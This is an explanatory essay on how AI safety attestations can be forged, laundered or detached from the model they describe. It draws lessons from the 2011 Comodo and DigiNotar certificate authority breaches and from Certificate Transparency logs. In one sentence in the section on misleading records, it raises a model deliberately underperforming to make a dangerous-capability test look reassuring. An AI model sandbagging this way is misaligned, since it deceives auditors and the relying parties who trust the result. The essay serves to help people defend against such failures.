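# Preventing forged AI safety attestations: lessons from certificate authority failures

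## What an AI safety attestation is and how it can be false

An AI safety attestation is a signed claim about an AI model, a computation or the organisation behind them. It might state that a model refused a certain share of dangerous requests, or that an outside auditor examined a company's safeguards. A hospital buying a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one, usually cannot repeat the tests, so it acts on the attestation instead. Anyone who does this is called a relying party.

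Such statements matter more now because governments have started to ask for the work behind them. Under a voluntary accord, six large AI companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) covered the signing in September in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. State laws, federal bills and industry proposals also push for this work, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Statements are worth faking when they satisfy a law or win a customer.

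### Evaluation, audit and attestation

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, which helps anyone who wants to make a weak claim sound strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable AI developers, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Sending a model 1,200 dangerous requests and counting the refusals is an evaluation. An audit would include checking whether the company sells the same model that was tested, and whether its staff can switch the safeguards off.

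ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard whose definition Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, describes attestation as deciding that the evidence shows that a set of requirements has been met, and then issuing a statement to that effect. Under the standard, this statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. The standard calls a company's attestation to its own conduct a declaration, while an outside body can issue a certification. In computing, the term also covers statements made without a human decision, such as a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded.

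### An example record

The record below is invented, as are the companies and model it names. The issuer is Corvane Assurance, a testing firm, and the subject is Larkfield-3, a language model developed by Larkfield AI. The relying party is a hospital group that wants the model to answer patients' questions.

| Field | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | SHA-256: 9f2c71d0…a34be8 (64 characters in full) | Identifies the exact file that took the test |
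| Evaluation and version | Harmful Request Refusal Test, version 2.1 | Identifies the questions and scoring rules |
| Result | Refused 1,164 of 1,200 requests (97%) | Gives the outcome |
| Test conditions | Larkfield's standard instructions to the model; misuse filter on; English text; one attempt per request | Gives the settings under which the result holds |
| Issuer | Corvane Assurance, with the identifier of its public key | Names who answers for the statement |
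| Date | 2 November 2026 | Fixes when Corvane signed |
| Expiry | 2 May 2027 | Fixes when reliance should stop |

Corvane's digital signature covers all seven fields. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that produces something close to this, tying digests of a model, the test code and the test data to a single result. The prototype is stricter than the invented attestation in one respect, because somebody could change the questions behind a name like "version 2.1" without changing the name. A digest of the questions would expose the change, and the questions could stay secret.

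### Digests, signatures and chains of trust

A digest is a short, fixed-length string that serves as a file's fingerprint. A mathematical procedure called a hash function, here SHA-256, computes it from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing even one of the billions of numbers that make up a model (its weights) gives a completely different one. Anyone who holds the file can recompute the digest and check whether it matches.

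A digest matches only one exact version of a model, which is useful but can also be inconvenient. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the compressed copy has a new digest even where it behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues handle this with an extra attestation that links the original's digest to the copy's. This establishes where the copy came from, but whether a test score for the original also applies to the copy is still a matter of judgement.

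A digital signature connects a record to a key. Corvane generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a record *m*, its software computes the digest *H(m)* and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*). The hospital recomputes the digest from the record it received and runs Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which returns true or false. If someone has edited 97% to read 99%, the digest differs and Verify returns false. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a properly implemented digital signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that the data has not changed, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later.

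The hospital still needs to know that the public key is Corvane's, because a public key is only a number, and anyone can generate one and label it "Corvane". A certificate is a signed statement of which public key belongs to which website or company. The organisation that checks the applicant and signs the certificate is a certificate authority (CA). The CA's signature must be checked too, using the CA's own public key, which may come with a certificate from another CA higher up. The chain ends at a root certificate, which its owner signs with its own key. Mathematics can't show that a root deserves trust, so the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which roots their software will accept, through what they call root programmes. In August 2020, Firefox accepted 147 roots from 52 organisations. The hospital's software checks the record, then Corvane's certificate, then each CA above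 it until it reaches a root on its list, and rejects the record if any step fails.

AI attestations have no settled equivalent of this arrangement. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) observe in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that signing model outputs at commercial scale would need a system for managing keys that does not yet exist for AI.

If every check passes, the hospital knows that somebody with Corvane's private key signed this exact text and that a CA on its list linked the key to Corvane, but it does not know whether anyone ran the test. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signed credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims". The party checking a credential is supposed to confirm that it is authentic and current, then apply its own rules before relying on the contents.

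Even the narrow guarantee depends on the underlying mathematics being sound. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any signature schemes are affected. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes. An issuer whose records must stay checkable for years has good reason to move to those schemes early.

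### How a record can mislead

If a thief copies Corvane's private key, or an employee uses it without permission, the resulting record passes every check. Under NIST's definition of non-repudiation, a signature traces data to "a specific entity in possession of the private key", so verifying the signature cannot show whether that entity is the owner or a thief. The date field is little help, because whoever holds the key also writes the date. The remaining defense is revocation, the withdrawal of Corvane's certificate before it expires, which protects only relying parties who check for it.

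A secure key does not help if Corvane itself signs a false claim. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a scheme for signing the traffic between customers and hosted models, states that if an issuer is malicious, or the checker was wrong to trust it, an attestation proves only that the issuer signed it. *MemStrata* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, similarly states that the digests and signatures for its published results reveal later changes to the released files but do not stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a test run. An honest issuer can also sign a false claim, for example if an analyst attaches a score to the wrong model version, one of the human mistakes that Schnabl and colleagues expect automatic binding of digests to prevent. A developer can give an honest auditor false logs. The model can also deceive the auditor by deliberately underperforming, which would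 make a test of dangerous abilities look reassuring.

Because payment can bias auditors, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Having hardware sign the result instead of a person leaves less room to fabricate it, but this moves some of the trust to the hardware's manufacturer and doesn't fix a bad test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a system that scores funding applications, but its warning applies widely. If the scoring criteria are flawed, attestation shows only that the system applied them consistently. Corvane's 1,200 requests were all in English, but the hospital's patients may not all use English.

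A true record can also end up attached to the wrong model. Ristea and Mavroudis explain how this happens without anybody cheating. A hosted model's name refers to a service that its provider assembles from weights, instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the provider may change any of these while keeping the name. They call a safety claim "bound" if its identifier refers to the same configuration whenever and wherever people intend to use the claim. Otherwise the claim is "unbound", which means it may be true of some system, but a later reader has no reliable way to find out which. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The company reversed the change within four days, and the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before the update could not know whether their findings still held.

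Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether the provider's own labels solve the problem. OpenAI attached a code to some responses, which its documentation described as identifying the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes across six model names, using one account and the same prompt and settings throughout. The steadiest name, a dated snapshot that users generally treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes, the most frequent of which appeared in under 19% of responses. Another name returned 223. These counts may overstate how much the models changed, because OpenAI has never documented precisely what alters the code, and some of the variation may only reflect requests reaching different servers. They do show that a customer could not have used the code to confirm that the current system was the one audited.

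The digest in Corvane's record partly solves this problem for a hospital that downloads the model. But this hospital uses Larkfield-3 over the internet, so it sees only the name and has no file from which to compute a digest. A digest of the weights also doesn't cover the misuse filter, which may account for a good part of the 97%. The problem is worse when another company hosts a copy of the model, because that company may have compressed it or removed its safeguards.

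Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can also become misleading over time, in some respects "within days or weeks", so the six months on Corvane's record seems long. If Larkfield loosens its filter in the third week, the product no longer matches the stated test conditions, but the record does not expire for more than five months and its signature still verifies. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings carry explicit conditions as well as a validity period, and lapse automatically once a condition fails. This would improve on an expiry date alone, provided that someone outside Larkfield can see when the filter changes.

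Omission may be the hardest of these problems, because the record can be free of errors. Larkfield might commission four evaluations and publish only the one it passed. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information, and that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. *MemStrata* partly addresses this by fixing the full list of test cases in advance and accounting for each one. This makes a missing failure visible within a run, but it cannot reveal a whole run that nobody reported. Brundage and colleagues call the company-level version the completeness problem, where an auditor has to confirm that it has seen every relevant system, training run and decision process. The problem arises at the upper end of their four-level scale of assurance, and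 they consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

### Forgery and laundering

A forged attestation is one that its apparent issuer never authorised. The forger may have altered the text, stolen the issuer's signing key or obtained a certificate in the issuer's name. Laundering makes a weak or false claim look verified by passing it through a reputable signer or a chain of reports, and every signature may be genuine.

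Laundering could begin with Larkfield testing its own model and writing a summary. A consultancy then signs a letter confirming that it has read the summary. An online marketplace relies on the letter to list Larkfield-3 as "independently reviewed", and the hospital records the model as audited in its purchasing file. Nobody has forged anything, but what ISO would call a declaration now resembles a certification, even though the only evidence for it is still Larkfield's own test.

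A valid certificate can mislead when a company uses it to support a claim it doesn't cover. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, governs how an organisation manages information, whereas AI safety claims concern how a model behaves. A company that presents ISO 27001 certification as proof that its model is safe is misusing the certificate. Official audit requirements can encourage this misuse if legislators define them too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

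Forgery and laundering need different defences. Better key storage, prompt revocation and public records of what an issuer has signed help against forgery but do little about laundering. To detect laundering, the relying party has to trace the claim back to whoever did the testing and find out what that party saw. An attack can also combine the two. An impostor who deceives a CA into certifying a key under Corvane's name has laundered a false identity through an honest signer, and every record the impostor then signs with that key is a forgery that passes the hospital's checks.

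## The certificate authority breaches of 2011

Before 2011, browser makers relied heavily on audits to decide which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust. A company that wanted to become a CA had an auditor check it against a published standard, and browser makers who were satisfied added its root certificate to their lists. Their browsers then accepted its certificates for any website. A small Dutch firm could certify a key for google.com without Google's consent, and a browser would treat that certificate like one from the CA that Google had hired. Google had no dependable way of finding out.

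This made the whole system about as strong as its weakest CA. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom noted in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) that hundreds of companies worldwide acted as CAs. To take an invented example, if intruders had a 1% chance of breaching each of 200 CAs in a given year, independently of the others, their chance of breaching at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attackers can do better by looking for the CA with the worst defences. A website owner who paid extra for a careful CA got no protection from an impostor who obtained a certificate from a careless one.

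### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo, a large CA, let partner companies approve certificate orders on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into one partner's account and ordered nine certificates, for names that included Google's mail service and the login pages of Yahoo and Skype. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker did not compromise Comodo's own infrastructure or signing keys. Comodo's systems nevertheless signed what the partner's account requested. *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, criticised Comodo for trusting partners whose network security it did not oversee.

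An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately. The company quickly revoked all nine certificates and alerted the browser makers, including Mozilla on the evening of 16 March. Mozilla worried that an attacker who controlled a victim's network might also block the browser's revocation check, so it built a list of the certificates' serial numbers into Firefox for the browser to reject.

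A broader penalty would have been hard to apply because removing trust in Comodo risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. Comodo had also issued the certificates directly from a root. If it had used a separate intermediate certificate for each partner, browsers could have cut off only the one partner. Mozilla kept quiet until its patched versions came out on 22 March, and then admitted that it should have warned users sooner.

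### DigiNotar, June to August 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates, "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the system that Dutch public bodies used to secure their communications. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach and published interim findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later.

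The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Issuing it required administrator rights on a CA server and an active signing key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request, and staff activated each key with a smartcard. While a key was active, the module would sign requests from a CA server, so the intruder did not have to steal the key. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when its staff had activated which keys.

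The building was better protected than the network. To reach the CA servers in person, an employee had to pass several electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check. But all the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and Prins judged the password weak. He also found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers he examined, and no secure central log. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers.

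Investigators identified 531 false certificates carrying 53 names, and warned that the list was incomplete. Besides Google, the names included Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA, Mossad and the Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network. The intruder had left a signature in one script that investigators recognized from the Comodo breach.

DigiNotar found the first false certificates on 19 July, when an automated daily test resumed after a failure. The test compared issued certificates with back-office records, and they didn't match. The company revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It called in an outside security firm, and by the end of the month its employees believed they had contained the problem.

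DigiNotar did not make the intrusion public. The Dutch government, whose certificates DigiNotar issued, first learned of the problem from its German counterpart on 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar discovered it. DigiNotar reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September. Comodo had alerted the browser makers within about a day and a half.

The silence mattered because the July clean-up had missed a certificate that worked for any address ending in google.com. Prins found that its serial number did not appear in the CA system's records, so DigiNotar could not have found it by searching them. DigiNotar's status service, which browsers could query to check whether a certificate had been revoked, also reported it as "good". That was the normal answer for a serial number with no record under the standard of the time. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to report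 every unknown serial number as revoked.

The logs were also unreliable, because they were stored on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering. Investigators could treat suspicious entries as clues, but they couldn't conclude from a clean log that nothing had happened. The CA software might even have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Because of this possibility, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those that DigiNotar had issued properly.

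### Who was affected, and who noticed

From 4 August, an attacker used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran on a massive scale. Victims who tried to reach Gmail reached the attacker's server instead, and their browsers accepted it as Google. The attacker could read their email, capture their passwords and login cookies, and use their mailboxes to reset passwords on other services such as Facebook and Twitter.

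The scale is known only because many of the victims' browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's status service, which logged the requests. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the sampled addresses outside Iran belonged to services that hide users' locations. They called the total a very rough guide to the number of people, because several users can share an address, one user can have several, and some older browsers never sent the request. DigiNotar had access to some of this evidence at the time. On 28 July it noticed somebody in Iran checking a false certificate, and the heavy traffic began a week later.

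An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack when he posted on a Google support forum on 28 August (27 August in the Dutch justice inspectorate's account) that Chrome had shown a certificate warning. The certificate was valid under the ordinary rules, but Chrome ran an extra check, called pinning, on certificates for Google's own sites. German and Dutch government security teams passed on the news, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August.

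Luck played a large part in this. The attacker had impersonated a company whose own browser included a special check for the company's sites. Most of the other names on the list had no such protection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that other false certificates had been used in much smaller attacks, since the status service had also received requests about those certificates and about serial numbers that nobody could identify.

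### What the audits had certified

DigiNotar held a valid audit certificate throughout. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that the company's management system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards, including ETSI TS 101 456, the standard for qualified certificates. The audit certificate was to run for three years, with yearly follow-up audits. It lists the policies and services it covers, but no servers, tests or findings. Readers could learn from it that DigiNotar had approved procedures, but not whether a single password gave access to every CA server.

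An earlier audit opinion stated its limits more openly. In the *Independent Auditors' Report*, which De Bruijn (2008) signed for PricewaterhouseCoopers in December 2008, the auditors assessed a statement by DigiNotar's management about the previous eighteen months. They tested a selection of transactions and checked whether controls worked. They warned that errors or fraud might still go undetected, and that later changes could invalidate their conclusions for future periods.

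Under Dutch law, a CA with a valid certificate from a designated auditor was legally presumed to meet the requirements for qualified certificates, as the Rotterdam district court explained (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013). Every CA registered with the telecoms regulator, OPTA, had such a certificate. OPTA did not supervise website certificates, the kind that the attacker used in Iran, so these received even less oversight.

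OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration in September 2011, and the company's bankruptcy trustee objected. According to OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), the trustee argued that the audits had never criticised the single Windows domain or the missing central log. OPTA replied that an auditor's failure to object to a measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. In its view, DigiNotar had broken the standard's requirements on limiting access and separating roles. An opinion piece in the Dutch trade publication Computable (2011) was harsher. It argued that the yearly audit should have caught all five main weaknesses in Fox-IT's interim findings, from unpatched software to the missing log.

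If OPTA and the opinion piece are right, the problem was the inspection rather than the standard. Much of the problem probably came from how the auditors worked, since an auditor of a management system can confirm that a company has access rules without trying to get from the office network to the CA servers. But DigiNotar also had another firm do regular penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and the intruder still got in. One lesson Hoogstraaten and colleagues drew was to avoid always using the same testing team.

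Even a much better yearly audit could have missed the intruder, who was active only from mid-June to late July, between two visits. An auditor who found and fixed every weakness in November 2010 would have made the breach less likely, but could not have detected false certificates that did not yet exist. PricewaterhouseCoopers was also slow to withdraw its audit certificate. It did so on 21 September 2011, more than three weeks after the breach became public and a week after OPTA had ended DigiNotar's registration, and gave the company's bankruptcy the day before as the reason.

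### The government takeover and its cost

At first DigiNotar assured officials that the breach affected only certificates sold under its own brand. That assurance lasted until the afternoon of Friday 2 September, when Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates, according to the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie) in its *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*. Ministers met the same evening and agreed with Vasco, DigiNotar's American owner, that the state would take over DigiNotar's operations. That night the interior minister told the press that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar's certificates and could not guarantee that its own websites were reliable.

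Part of the aim was to protect the certificates of suppliers that had done nothing wrong, because officials feared that browser makers would reject every certificate issued under the Dutch state's root. Most browser makers that had not already dropped DigiNotar did so after the announcement. Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered its removal from the trust lists unavoidable because nobody could tell which certificates were genuine.

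Removal also threatened the services that still used DigiNotar. Microsoft planned a Windows update for 6 September that would block DigiNotar's certificates, and officials worried that this would interrupt automatic traffic between computers, possibly including payments. At their request, Microsoft made the update optional in the Netherlands until 13 September, when it was due to become automatic. This gave organisations time to switch, but it left Dutch users who skipped the update exposed to certificates that their government no longer trusted.

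Replacing the certificates took a great deal of work, much of it by organisations that had probably never thought about their CA before:

- The government declared DigiD, the system that citizens use to log in to public services, safe again on 6 September, after replacing its certificates.
- Some municipalities struggled with the change, so officials put together seven teams of specialists to help them.
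- The legal profession still had about 13,000 certificates to replace in the second week of the crisis.
- The vehicle registration agency lost its connection to post offices.

The professional bodies of notaries and bailiffs, whose members used DigiNotar's certificates to register deeds, went to court to keep them valid until replacements arrived. They lost on 27 September, and all qualified and government certificates were revoked the next day. Dependence on DigiNotar also limited Fox-IT's investigation. Fox-IT could not shut down and copy two of DigiNotar's systems because the tax and customs administration needed them running.

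The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie judged that the crisis organisation had worked effectively. The Dutch Safety Board, which looked at how public bodies had managed digital security in general, was more critical. According to Computable, it found that leaders of these bodies were much too distant from the subject to direct it properly.

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, two months after it discovered the breach, while Comodo stayed in business. To its credit, Comodo had disclosed its incident quickly and could list all nine false certificates. But it was too big to remove without breaking much of the web, and browser makers had few penalties between blocking individual certificates and removing a whole CA. They developed more gradual penalties for the removals that began in 2015.

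### An issuer's own records

Corvane, the invented testing firm, could face the same problem as DigiNotar. Suppose an intruder uses its signing system to produce a false record stating that Larkfield-3 refused 99% of dangerous requests, and the hospital asks Corvane whether the record is genuine. If the intruder left no entry in Corvane's register, Corvane has nothing to revoke, and a status service that worked like DigiNotar's would return "good". Neither keeping the private key in secure hardware nor passing an audit the previous autumn would have prevented this. An issuer's own records therefore cannot be the only evidence of what it signed. Someone outside Corvane's control must keep a list of its attestations, as public logs have done for web certificates since 2013, and the hospital's software must reject any record that is not on the list.

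## Public logs of certificates, from 2013

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue, so that anyone can look for false ones. Work on it began in 2011, the year of the DigiNotar breach, and Google opened the first log in March 2013. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the technical specification, *Certificate Transparency*, that June. The logs are meant to let a website's owner find out quickly about a false certificate, but they do not stop a CA from issuing one.

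### How a certificate gets into a log

Before issuing a certificate, a CA usually signs a near-identical draft, called a precertificate, and sends it to several logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it in place of the real certificate. Each log checks that the draft's signatures lead back to a root certificate on the log's list, which keeps out spam and establishes which CA is responsible. The specification treats a wrongly issued precertificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate, so a CA cannot excuse a false entry by calling it only a draft.

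The log replies immediately with a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Apple's software accepts only logs that set this period at 24 hours or less. The CA then puts the timestamps from the various logs in the final certificate, so the bank's web server needs no changes and a customer's browser does not have to contact a log while the page loads.

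The browser checks these promises along with the CA's signature and rejects the certificate if they are missing. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since April 2018. Firefox began requiring them on desktop in February 2025 and on Android in November 2025. Chrome and Apple's Safari require two promises for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one.

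The logs would be much less useful without this refusal. In 2011, victims' browsers accepted a google.com certificate that was missing from DigiNotar's own records. A browser enforcing today's rule would reject that certificate unless somebody had logged it, in which case Google could have found it within about a day. Laurie and colleagues point out that a false certificate can stay hidden no longer than the log's maximum delay, if the log works correctly.

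Monitors look for false entries by downloading every new log entry and searching for specific domain names. A website owner can run a monitor or subscribe to one. Anyone else can also search the logs, because the specification forbids log operators from imposing conditions on retrieving or sharing the data. After a false certificate is found, the owner still has to persuade the CA to revoke it or browser makers to block it.

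### Proofs from a Merkle tree

A browser or auditor needs to confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log, and a monitor needs to confirm that the operator has not altered or deleted old entries. Certificate Transparency makes both checks possible with a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left.

Take a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. The operator computes a digest of each entry, *L0* to *L7*, then a digest of each neighbouring pair, and so on up to a single digest called the root:

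```
                     root
                 /          \
            A                    B
          /   \                /   \
        P       Q            R       S
       / \     / \          / \     / \
     L0   L1 L2   L3      L4   L5 L6   L7
```

With *H* for the SHA-256 hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the rules are:

- digest of an entry = *H*(0 ‖ entry)
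- digest of a pair = *H*(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. Every digest is 32 bytes long. Changing one character in entry 5 changes *L5*, which changes *R*, *B* and finally the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, so it cannot later deny having published that version of the log.

To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of the three digests *L4*, *S* and *A*. The person checking already has the entry, so they can compute *L5* themselves and work upwards:

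1. *R* = *H*(1 ‖ *L4* ‖ *L5*)
2. *B* = *H*(1 ‖ *R* ‖ *S*)
3. root = *H*(1 ‖ *A* ‖ *B*)

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. An operator who had left it out would need to find other data that hashes to the same root, which means breaking SHA-256.

An inclusion proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log of that size needs 30 digests of 32 bytes each, a total of 960 bytes. Downloading the digests of all the entries would take about 34 gigabytes.

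An inclusion proof concerns only one version of the log. To check that the operator has only added entries since an earlier version, a monitor asks for a consistency proof. Suppose it saved the signed root when the log had six entries. *S* did not exist yet, and the root was *H*(1 ‖ *A* ‖ *R*). The operator now sends *A*, *R* and *S*. The monitor checks that *A* and *R* produce the old root, and that all three produce the new one. If both checks succeed, entries 0 to 5 are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered entry 2, *A* would be different, and no single value of *A* could produce both roots. This proof is also small, with at most 31 digests for a log of 2³⁰ entries.

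Browsers generally accept the log's promise without asking for an inclusion proof. This saves time, but someone else has to check afterwards that the promised entries appeared. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that with newer kinds of transparency log, users' software checks the inclusion proof.

### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs relate to a particular root, so a dishonest operator could keep two trees with different roots. In what security researchers call a split view, the operator shows the victim a tree containing a false certificate for the bank and shows the bank a tree without it. Each root has a valid signature and every proof works within its own tree, so neither the victim nor the bank can detect the deception alone.

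Two contradictory signed roots prove that the operator cheated, but someone has to see both. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers, monitors and auditors to exchange the roots they had seen, a practice called gossip, and left the details to a later document. An overview by A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, describes several ways to do this, including one that attaches the information to ordinary traffic. Certificate Transparency still has no built-in check for split views.

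Privacy is one obstacle, because a browser that queries a log about a particular certificate reveals which website its user is visiting. Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers could query the log through an auditor they trust, or request proofs for certificates in batches.

For now, much of the protection comes from using several logs and from the browser makers' rules for them. Apple, for example, forbids logs from presenting conflicting views and requires them to be available 99% of the time. Because browsers require promises from more than one log, an attacker would probably need help from at least two operators. But CAs choose which approved logs to use, so a corrupt CA can pick the ones it finds easiest to influence.

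transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes a more direct defence, the use of witnesses. A witness is an independent party that records the last root it accepted from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification for these signatures, software can require a minimum number of them before it accepts an inclusion proof.

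Suppose a log has five witnesses and its users require signatures from three. An operator with two conflicting trees would need six signatures, three for each tree, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees, so the operator would have to corrupt at least one witness. If users required four signatures, the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses, but the log would also stop working whenever two were offline.

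This reasoning assumes that the victim and the bank rely on the same five witnesses. If they relied on two separate groups, the operator could show a different tree to each group. Witnesses also do not judge the entries, so they would sign a root that covers a false certificate if entries had only been added to the log, never changed or removed.

Witnessing is at an early stage. In 2026 transparency.dev listed witnesses for testing and staging, but its team was still preparing the production version.

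### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A case from 2025 shows how long a false entry can sit in a public log. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates website names into numeric addresses for millions of devices. Someone who had a trusted certificate for that address and could intercept a user's traffic could see which websites the user looked up and redirect the user to other sites.

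Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had been testing its issuing system and someone had entered the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", so this may be true, but Fina had still skipped the required check that the applicant controlled the address.

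Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs. It issued the first on 18 February 2024. If it logged that certificate at the time, as CAs normally do, the evidence had been public for over 18 months when somebody raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid, the oldest issued on 24 May. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within 35 minutes of issue. Its staff probably knew that these certificates should not stay in use, but Cloudflare learned of them only from outsiders.

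Cloudflare was well placed to notice because it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. But the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses, and Cloudflare had not switched it on for all of its own domains because the alerts were too noisy. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.

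People then tried to warn Cloudflare through its programme for reporting security flaws, but staff misjudged the reports on both 2 and 3 September. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on the morning of 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning, less than 20 hours after the team had seen the message.

Few other people had much reason to examine Fina's certificates. Microsoft's software and an EU trust service provider trusted the CA by default, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Within about a day of Zhang drawing attention to Fina, other members of the Mozilla discussion group reported more apparent mistakes, which anyone could have found earlier by searching. These included a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle, and certificates for website names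 with spaces in them.

Luck also helped, because a dishonest CA could have kept the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that looks up website addresses does not, and it would still have accepted the certificates if it trusted the CA. Cloudflare acknowledged this and said it was working on extending the requirement to other software. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

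### Logs for software and AI services

The same method can record digests of software. Open-source developers already use a public log run by Sigstore, a free signing service, and Apple has built a log into Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. These servers have to decrypt users' personal data because a model cannot work on encrypted text, so users have to trust that the software will not keep or leak it.

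Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set out the design in 2024. Apple publishes digests of all the code that runs on the servers in an append-only log. Each server produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. Before sending a request, the user's device compares the reports with the log, and encrypts the request so that only matching servers can read it. The device has the same role as the browser in Certificate Transparency, since it rejects servers that run unlogged software. To install a special version to spy on one person, Apple or an intruder would have to list that version publicly or find a way around the hardware's report.

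Researchers cannot learn what software does from its digest, so Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it or once relevant updates were available, whichever came first. A harmful version could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it, although Apple could not secretly remove it from the log. The log also does not measure how well the model behaves.

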